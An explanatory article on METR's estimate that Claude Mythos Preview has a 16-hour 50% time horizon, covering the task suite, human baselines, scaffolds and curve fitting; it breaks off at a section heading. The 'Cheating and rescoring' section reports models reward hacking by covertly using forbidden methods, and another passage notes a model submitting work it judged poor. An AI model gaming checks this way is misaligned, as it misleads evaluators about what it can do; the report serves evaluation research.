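# Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon on METR's task suite

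## What did METR report about Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. On 8 May, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published an estimate that the model's *50% time horizon* was at least 16 hours. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that the test results leave plausible) was 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate was the highest METR had published and the first in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable.

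### METR and the model it tested

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California. Its staff split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to provide outside assessments of leading AI models. It had about 30 people in April 2026, according to a New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express. Most of its money comes from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models.

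METR is best known for a chart, first published in March 2025, that plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and investors now study the chart as closely as AI researchers do. Journalists often compare it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip keeps doubling. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that this comparison is limited because Moore's law concerns a physical quantity that engineers can measure directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate, open to criticism and improvement.

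METR had access to Mythos Preview before the public had heard of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes it as the most capable model Anthropic had built. It could find unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and could write working attacks that used them. Anthropic decided not to release it generally, largely because of these abilities. Instead, it set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model for cybersecurity.

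Anthropic began using the first early version internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's systems. METR had access to an early version for a limited period in March. According to the system card, METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both tested the model before release, and Anthropic used their findings in its overall risk assessment. Part of that assessment concerned autonomy, in particular whether the model could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

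The card's account of this outside testing doesn't include a time horizon, so the figure didn't become public until a month after the model did. Such a gap is normal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, explains that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR publishes the result once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in.

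### What a 50% time horizon is

METR's suite consists of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a *task length*, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR measured most of these lengths by timing paid experts, and estimated the rest. An AI model then attempts the same tasks. It tends to fail more often on longer ones. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to predict its chance of success at any task length.

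The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of completing the task is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 with a time horizon of about four minutes, roughly the time a person might take to look up a fact on Google. Working alone on software tasks of about that length, GPT-4 succeeds roughly half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* mentions two longer tasks that METR uses as reference points. Training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that holds up against deliberately misleading pictures takes about four hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon is equivalent to two full working days.

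A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length might solve half of them every time and the other half never, or it might have an even chance on each one. METR says the actual pattern is between these two, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, while its results on the rest varied between attempts. A 50% time horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do any particular task.

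A 50% success rate is also a low bar for anyone who wants to rely on the result. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which good human timings are hard to get. A few broken tasks would also badly distort the estimate.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The most common misreading is that it measures how long a model can work unattended, which METR explicitly rejects on its page. Even careful accounts come close to this mistake. The New York Times profile introduces the chart by saying that people wanted to know how long AI agents could work before getting stuck. When an AI agent succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes the code in one go and has less to look up. Mythos Preview might therefore finish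 a 16-hour task in a fraction of that time.

A model could also work for a week without showing a long time horizon. METR's example is a batch of 1,000 maths problems that each take a person an hour. METR counts the batch as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide up the problems and work on them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split up this way. A typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

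### The announcement of 8 May

According to The Decoder, METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more and gave 8.5 to 55 hours as the 95% confidence interval. The estimate came from an early version of the model, which METR had tested for a limited period in March 2026. METR described the value as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR called measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage".

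On the same day, according to the log on its page, METR added "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to the chart, along with a notice that now appears beside the graph: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The notice applies to any model that scores above 16 hours, including later ones.

METR said that the suite could still be used to distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but that measurements in this range were not robust enough for precise comparisons between models or for projecting the trend forward. On METR's account, the May figure is good evidence that Mythos Preview belongs at the top of the range, though only weak evidence of how high its time horizon is.

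METR already knew that it had too few long tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original time horizon estimates had taken people eight hours or less. METR had released a larger suite in January. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced it, reported that the number of tasks of eight hours or longer had risen from 14 to 31 and that METR was already working on more. Just over three months later, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the new suite could measure.

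Mythos Preview was the last model on the chart in that form. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that METR had updated the plot point by point until it ended with Mythos in May. METR next reported in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's more recent evaluations of public models.

Mythos Preview was at the top of METR's chart, but the chart did not include every model available in May 2026. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. After it added Mythos Preview, its page still listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon.

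### At least 16 hours, or 17.4?

METR's headline figure for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is "at least 16 hours". The point estimate in the data behind its chart is about 1,045 minutes, or 17.4 hours. Journalists report 16 or 17 hours, usually without the "at least".

These figures all come from the same test. The point estimate of 17.4 hours is the task length at which the fitted curve for Mythos Preview crosses a 50% success rate. The curve gives a value to the minute even when few tasks are near that length, and a chart needs such a value to plot a point. METR does not trust that precision above 16 hours, so its headline reports only that the estimate is above 16 hours.

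Despite the phrase "at least", METR's results do not rule out a time horizon below 16 hours, because the confidence interval extends down to 8.5 hours. A true value of 10 or 12 hours would be compatible with the results, and so would one of 40.

Press accounts also change the claim. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, reported that the model had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, and added that METR regards measurements at that level as noisy. The caution is fair, but completing some 16-hour tasks is a lesser achievement than having an even chance of completing tasks of that length. A model with a time horizon of six or eight hours could be expected to complete a few. Writers who use the chart data instead get 17.4 hours and round it to 17. The choice between 16 and 17 hardly matters, since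 the two published values differ by 1.4 hours and the interval around them is more than 46 hours wide. "At least 16 hours" is the better form to quote, provided that the interval is included.

### The early version and the one Anthropic released

"Early" in METR's label means that METR tested a snapshot from before the release. Snapshots, also called checkpoints, are copies of a model that developers save during training. Anthropic's partners received a later version on 7 April. Unless the system card states otherwise, its results also come from the final snapshot, so they describe a slightly different model from the one METR tested.

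The clearest evidence that the two versions differ in ability comes from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early checkpoint and then received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports stronger results for the newer checkpoint, including on two simulated company networks that take a long chain of steps to break into. The newer checkpoint completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can change estimates of what AI can do, even without a new release.

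Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar view after combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. It calls the April version much stronger than the early one and places the early one very close to GPT-5.5. On the index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Taken at face value, these estimates put the two versions of Mythos Preview four or five months of ordinary progress apart, but the error margins are wide, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for the April version's lead alone.

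METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks but also covers much other software and machine learning work, so a gap in hacking skill may not carry over in full. But Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, counts the time horizon among the results that came from the early checkpoint, which he says "seems to be notably less capable" than the April release. METR's figure probably understates the model that Anthropic's partners received, though nobody has measured by how much on these tasks. Running the April version through the same 228 tasks would probably not have measured the difference reliably, since a higher score would have been even further into the range that METR had just marked as unreliable.

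## What tasks was the model tested on, and how long do they take people?

METR tested Mythos Preview on Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a suite of tasks. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The tasks are grouped into about 80 *task families* of one to 20 similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gives the example of a family of crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model's results within a family tend to be correlated, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

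The suite draws on three collections, which METR also used for its first suite in 2025.

| Collection | Kind of task | Time for a person | Tasks in first suite | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
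| Total | | | 170 | 228 |

### What the tasks look like

SWAA stands for "software atomic actions". In one of these tasks, a person or a model sees four file names and picks the one most likely to contain a password. METR wrote the collection because it needed scores for early models such as GPT-2 to trace the trend back to 2019, and those models failed all the longer tasks. The SWAA tasks should be trivial for Mythos Preview, but they make up 29% of the suite.

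All the tasks that take people between one minute and eight hours, and most of the longer ones, come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). Each task consists of written instructions, often some starting code or data, and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues describe several from the first suite. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from a few example files, then write a script that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips that makes a program for testing trading strategies on past data run 30 times faster, without breaking any of its functions.

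The RE-Bench tasks are open-ended problems in machine learning research. In one, a language model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, are in the wrong order, and the goal is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. This takes some understanding of how such networks work and a lot of experimenting.

Some long tasks depend more on specialist knowledge than on a long series of steps. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), METR researcher David Rein described one based on MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The solver has to find two inputs that produce the same fingerprint in METR's modified version of the algorithm. Attacks on the original have been published, but the solver has to know which one applies and how to adapt it. Rein thought METR had never timed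 anyone on this task and had only estimated how long it takes.

METR keeps about 85% of the suite private to reduce the risk that AI companies train models on it. The public part includes all five RE-Bench tasks.

### The spread of task lengths

By METR's count, 66 of the 228 tasks take a person less than a minute, 131 take between a minute and eight hours, 26 take from eight hours to just under 16, and five take 16 hours or more. Mythos Preview's estimated time horizon falls in the same range as those last five.

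The first suite had even fewer tasks at the long end of the range. To build TH1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and added 73 from HCAST that it had left out of the original study and that had since passed its quality checks. It also revised 53 tasks and updated the human completion time for 26 of them. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

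METR had no strict rule for choosing the tasks it added, and it believes they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the older ones. The suite is therefore a collection of usable tasks METR had available, not a random sample of software engineers' work.

### How a task gets its length

METR calls a paid expert's timed attempt at a task a *baseline* and the person a *baseliner*. On HCAST tasks, baseliners work in the same computer environment as the AI models and generally get the same instructions. METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other baseliners. For the first suite, METR used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, said this timing work cost over $150,000 in a reply to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*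 (2025).

The length of a task is the *geometric mean* of the successful times. Suppose three experts finish a task in two, four and eight hours, and a fourth gives up. Multiplying the three successful times gives 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the task counts as four hours long. The ordinary average would be 4 hours 40 minutes. If the slowest expert had taken 16 hours, the geometric mean would rise only to about five hours, while the ordinary average would rise to 7 hours 20 minutes.

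METR prefers the geometric mean because it keeps the few people who take far longer than the rest from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts the performance of AI models better than the ordinary average does. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

The fourth expert in the example has no effect on the result, which is harder to defend. Failure is common. Of the 558 HCAST and RE-Bench baselines in the first suite, 286 succeeded. Rein argues for leaving failures out because a success proves that someone can do the task in that time, whereas a failure may only mean that METR chose the wrong expert or that the person got bored. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to abandon a hard task early for one where they could expect to earn more.

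But some people fail because the task is long. Counting only successes therefore makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longer ones, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. The contributor who writes as abstractapplic illustrates this with two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people anywhere from one to ten hours and another that takes from one to 100. If baseliners stop after about eight hours, the successful times for the two tasks will look much the same.

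Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI models, and got about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Even so, "a task that takes a person eight hours" means a task that took eight hours for the people who finished it, and many skilled people would not finish it.

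METR measured human performance differently for the other two collections. Its own employees timed the SWAA tasks with a web tool, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. For RE-Bench, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model passes if it reaches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

When nobody has completed a task while being timed, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes with the help of an outside expert. The estimate may draw on similar tasks or on trial runs that METR used to check that the task worked. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks in the first suite this way.

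Both methods are imprecise. METR compared repeated baselines of the same tasks and checked estimates against the times baseliners later achieved. It concluded that 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Running several baselines of one task reduces the error, but the error in an estimate can't be reduced this way.

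### Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths

METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In the first suite, it had measured six of 14, so it more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times.

The five measured tasks may be the five RE-Bench tasks, which all count as eight hours because that was the time limit. In any case, baseliners were unlikely to record a time much above eight hours, because METR did not pay them for longer attempts. The lengths of the five tasks at 16 hours or more are therefore almost certainly all estimates.

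The Mythos figure depends partly on judgement, because METR observed which tasks the model passed and failed, but a researcher estimated how long the hardest ones take people. Those estimates could be off by up to a factor of four in either direction, so a task listed at 16 hours might really take four hours, or 64. A shorter time is more likely, and METR expects most of its longest tasks to be overestimates, because the tasks at the top of a list of rough estimates tend to be ones that were overestimated. Kwa and colleagues had expected long tasks to be underestimated because only successful attempts were counted, but that can't bias the estimate for a task that nobody has completed under timed conditions.

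An account by abstractapplic, who contributed a long task to HCAST, shows how such an estimate can come about. No baseliner ever completed the task. METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited and managed, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but is uneasy about the incentive. The published data for the first suite listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

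One contributor's experience doesn't show that the other estimates are equally bad. The same author reran METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and found that the overall trend barely changed, probably because the models of early 2025 failed nearly all of those tasks whether METR listed them at 10 hours or 18. The author warned that this might not hold for later models, and it doesn't hold for Mythos Preview, which could hardly have reached a 16-hour time horizon without passing many tasks of eight hours or more. A later section covers how far errors in task length could shift its estimate.

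### Who the baseliners are

The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They have never seen the particular code or data before.

METR uses "two-hour task" to mean one that a person new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could finish in two hours. It says that someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, so its task lengths probably overstate how long experts would need for equivalent work in their own jobs.

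In a small experiment in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues compared how long different people took to resolve five real issues, such as bugs, from one of METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

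If the same ratio applied to a 16-hour task, an insider could finish it in one to three hours, but that is probably too short. The maintainers needed only five minutes for one of the issues and 20 for another, so much of the contractors' time must have gone into learning unfamiliar code, which should take up a smaller share of a two-day job. METR also designs its tasks to need little background. Still, the 16 hours in the Mythos estimate are how long a competent newcomer would take, and a company that compares them with its own experienced engineers' time will overrate the model.

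### Witkin's objection to the human sample

Nathan Witkin sharply criticises these human times in *Against the METR graph*, published in the AI publication Transformer. He calculates that METR had only about three successful baselines per task in the first suite. According to the HCAST paper, as Witkin quotes it, METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. He argues that nobody can generalise from three people in one social circle to software engineers as a whole, let alone to "humans", the word METR used in publicising its results.

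Witkin also objects to how baseliners were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they made more by taking longer. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so anyone who didn't expect to win it had a reason to go slowly. Witkin considers the pay structure and the gap between contractors and maintainers strong evidence that METR's task lengths are inflated. METR did not comment before the article appeared.

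Rein told AXRP that METR deliberately avoids a random sample of the public, because random people would not be doing these tasks in real life. It looks for people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise. That is a sound reply to the complaint about "humans", but it doesn't explain why the experts should come from METR's own circle. In its note on limits, METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

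The pay scheme gave people less reason to work slowly than it seems to. Someone who finished a task could start another at the same hourly rate, with a new chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues observed that the scheme tempted people to quit too early, which suggests that the incentive to linger wasn't strong. The scheme may still have slowed some people down, but nobody has measured by how much.

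METR's best defence is that the trend matters more than any single figure, so it was most important to apply the same conventions throughout. If every listed task length were double the true length, every model's time horizon would be doubled too, and the rate of growth would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. An expert can't answer a three-second question much faster than anyone else, but might finish a supposedly long task in a fraction of the listed time. Correcting the lengths would then shorten the long tasks more than the short ones, and progress would look slower. METR answers that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the doubling time. It also found that adding random errors to the human times hardly changed the results.

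This defence works well for a trend over several years, but much less well for a single estimate at the top of the scale. METR's note reports a concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines and their estimated lengths could be consistently wrong. The estimate for Mythos Preview depends on those tasks more than any earlier estimate did. Witkin is right that the human data cannot support a precise figure in hours, but the suite can still provide some evidence about which models are better, because every model attempts the same tasks.

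## How do passes and failures become a number of hours?

METR runs a model on every task several times before it fits the curve from which it reads the time horizon.

### Running the model

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. A *scaffold* is software that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results, step after step. The model and its scaffold together make up an AI agent.

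METR first connects the model to its systems. For an unreleased model, this includes setting up access controls and fixing problems with an unfamiliar interface. METR then runs the model on a small *development set* of tasks, separate from the test, to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Using separate tasks keeps METR from tailoring the set-up to the test tasks.

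METR then runs the main test. Its page gives six runs per task, while its note on modelling assumptions gives eight as typical. Each run starts afresh and can last many steps, up to a limit on time and on *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The whole test involves more than a thousand runs. In theory they take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure fails or a task needs repair.

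A tight token limit could make a model look worse than it is, so METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that most models' success rates levelled off at token counts far below the limit.

### Would a better scaffold have raised the score?

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In the version of Triframe that Kwa and colleagues describe, the model writes a plan before each step and proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model then rates each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating.

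Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. Many people suspect that METR would get longer time horizons with these agents. In February, METR (2026) tested this on two models it had already measured. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code instead of ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Codex instead of Triframe.

Neither change made a statistically significant difference. METR compared the scaffolds by randomly resampling the test data many times and recalculating the time horizons each time. Claude Code's time horizon was longer than ReAct's in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex's was longer than Triframe's in 14.5%.

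Part of the reason may be that people normally check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's tasks involve no human help. GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Opus 4.5 with Claude Code was still gaining from extra tokens near the limit, so METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon. The comparison does not include GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might suit the Codex scaffold better. METR doubts that this variant would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be sizeable.

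Another change of software also had little effect. In January, METR (2026) moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform it had built, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. When METR compared five models' scores on the first suite, two did significantly better on Vivaria. On the new suite, the differences almost disappeared. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had a time horizon of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

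These comparisons make it unlikely that METR's choice of scaffold reduced Mythos Preview's performance by a large factor, though none of them included that model. They don't show that METR achieved the model's best possible performance. Kwa and colleagues say that careful work on the set-up can make a very large difference, and they regard their own results as a reasonable lower bound because they put limited effort into that work. The same caution applies to Mythos Preview, which METR could test only for a limited period.

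### Cheating and rescoring

A model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One machine learning task in the first suite was to build a text-prediction model without certain operations, including division. According to Kwa and colleagues, AI models sometimes used forbidden methods indirectly, in ways an automatic check could not detect.

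METR therefore uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine those runs and decide whether to rescore them. Rescoring can also raise a model's score. In the scaffold comparison, METR corrected the scores of some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

For some models, the treatment of cheating affects the estimate more than anything else in the analysis. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's results, summarises METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It did publish an estimate for Mythos Preview, but that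 estimate also depends on reviewers having caught the runs in which the model cheated.

### Turning scores into passes

After the review, each run counts as a pass or a failure. Many tasks have only these two outcomes. Others give a score between 0 and 1, and METR sets a pass mark for them. On HCAST tasks, which make up most of the suite, the pass mark is the score that METR told the human experts to aim for.

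Counting each run as only a pass or a failure discards some information, because a run that just misses the pass mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing. When Kwa and colleagues used the full scores instead, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They kept the pass mark because, on most tasks, averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time.

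The result for each task is a success rate. A model that passes six runs out of eight has a success rate of 75%.

### The curve

METR assumes that a model's chance of passing a task depends only on the task's length, according to this formula:

**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the task length, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The *slope*, β (beta), determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

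If a task is as long as the time horizon, t/h is 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the predicted chance of success is one half, whatever the slope. The chance is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones.

The slope, β, determines how quickly the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing) rise with task length. Doubling the length multiplies these odds by 2^β, so they double when the slope is 1 and rise by about 41% when it is 0.5. A model with a steep curve is reliable up to a certain length and then soon starts failing, whereas a model with a shallow curve fails some short tasks and still passes some very long ones.

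Only the ratio of task length to time horizon matters in the formula, so lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds as lengthening it from eight hours to 16. On a graph where each doubling of task length takes up the same distance, the formula gives an S-shaped *logistic curve*.

Kwa and colleagues adapted this approach from *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. Statisticians usually use exam answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability at the same time. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it. This means that ability is measured directly in hours, and a new model's results don't change the estimates for older models.

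The disadvantage is that the formula treats all tasks that take humans four hours as equally hard for a model, even though GPT-5 consistently passes some tasks and consistently fails others of similar length. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for an AI model.

### Weights and fitting

METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A task alone in its family has a weight of 1, while each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four single-task families.

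This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. It matters most for SWAA, the collection of tasks that take people a few seconds. Its 66 tasks belong to just five families, so together they have at most the weight of about 18 separate tasks. METR reports that removing the weights changes time horizons by less than 10%.

METR then looks for the values of *h* and β that make the model's actual results most probable, a method known as *maximum likelihood*. For any pair of values, the formula predicts a success rate *p* for each task. METR compares this with the observed success rate *S*, and chooses the pair that gives the highest total, over all tasks, of:

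**weight × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]**

Because of the logarithms, confident mistakes lower a curve's total much more than uncertain ones. Suppose the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task and the model fails every run. With a weight of 1, that task contributes −6.9 to the total. If the model fails every run of a task near the time horizon, where the curve predicted 52%, the contribution is only −0.73, less than a ninth as large.

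Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon for any success level *p*:

**h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

For a success level of 50%, the expression in brackets is 1, so the result is *h*. For 80%, the expression is one quarter, so the result also depends on the slope.

### A worked example for Mythos Preview

Metavert's page quotes the data file behind METR's chart, which gives Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 3.1 hours. The page doesn't give the slope, but the two figures determine it as the natural logarithm of 4 divided by the natural logarithm of 17.4/3.1, or about 0.80.

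For a four-hour task, t/h is 4/17.4, or 0.23. Raising 0.23 to the power of 0.80 gives 0.31, and 1/1.31 is about 0.76. The curve therefore predicts that Mythos Preview passes a four-hour task about 76% of the time. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Task length | (t/h)^β | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.10 | 91% |
| 4 hours | 0.31 | 76% |
| 8 hours | 0.54 | 65% |
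| 16 hours | 0.94 | 52% |
| 32 hours | 1.63 | 38% |

These are predictions from the fitted curve, not the pass rates METR observed. No task in the suite takes 32 hours, so the last row is an extrapolation.

The predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 89% on a one-hour task to 50% on a 16-hour task. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader on METR's chart, is shallower. Its published time horizons, about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of about 0.60.

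The formula also gives values that METR doesn't publish. By the same curve, Mythos Preview's 90% time horizon would be a little over an hour, and its 99% time horizon about three minutes. The 99% value mostly reflects the shape METR assumed for the curve, which is another reason not to rely on it.

METR could have reached a similar estimate without any 16-hour tasks. For example, a model might pass 91% of the one-hour tasks and 65% of the eight-hour tasks in a suite with no other task lengths. Only one logistic curve fits both results exactly, and it falls to a 50% pass rate at about 17 hours.

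Now suppose the model improves to passing 95% of the one-hour tasks, with no change on the eight-hour tasks. The curve through these two points is steeper and falls to 50% at about 14 hours, so the model's 50% time horizon drops by three hours even though the model has improved.

The same thing happens with real data. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The 50% time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, probably because its time horizon was closer than any other model's to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

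METR did that analysis in March 2026, before it added Mythos Preview to the chart, and Mythos Preview is even closer to the upper end of the suite's range of task lengths. Of the 228 tasks, 197 take a person less than eight hours. The estimate of 17.4 hours therefore depends a good deal on the model's results on much shorter tasks, and on the assumption that its success rate keeps falling along the same curve as tasks get longer.

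Long tasks would affect the estimate more if there were more of them and the model failed them consistently. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't, to place the model's ability between them. The suite was already too easy to put a firm upper limit on Opus 4.6's ability. For Mythos Preview, the curve predicts a success rate of about 39% even on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite. This shortage of failures is one reason for the wide confidence interval.

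### The correction of 3 March 2026

Until early March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation overstated the time horizons of recent models. The program searched for the most probable values of *h* and β but also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, so it produced shallower curves than the data supported.

Statisticians call such a penalty *regularization* and often use one to keep a fit based on little data from becoming extreme. Here it had no good justification. It pulled the slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean a model does equally well on tasks of every length.

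When METR compared the two calculations, it found that the penalty had generally raised the 50% time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. It had also lowered the 80% time horizons of all models. The 50% horizons moved in different directions because a flatter curve still has to match the model's overall results, so it tends to pivot around the middle of the data. A strong model's curve crosses 50% at a length beyond most of the tasks, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to even longer tasks. For a weak model, the crossing moves to shorter tasks.

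Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR had added to the chart less than two weeks earlier, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from about 5.3 hours to 4.9. Estimates for earlier models changed less, which may have made the problem harder to notice. Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in 2025 and found that it hardly affected the long-term trend.

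The penalty is still in METR's program because leaving it in was simpler than rewriting the code. But METR has made it 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, so it no longer has any practical effect.

The estimate for Mythos Preview almost certainly uses the corrected method. According to the log on METR's page, METR fixed the mistake on 3 March and added Mythos Preview on 8 May. The data file that lists 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview also lists the corrected 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so those two figures are comparable. Comparing 17.4 hours with the older figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would make the difference between the models look about half as large.

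## Why does the confidence interval run from 8.5 to 55 hours?

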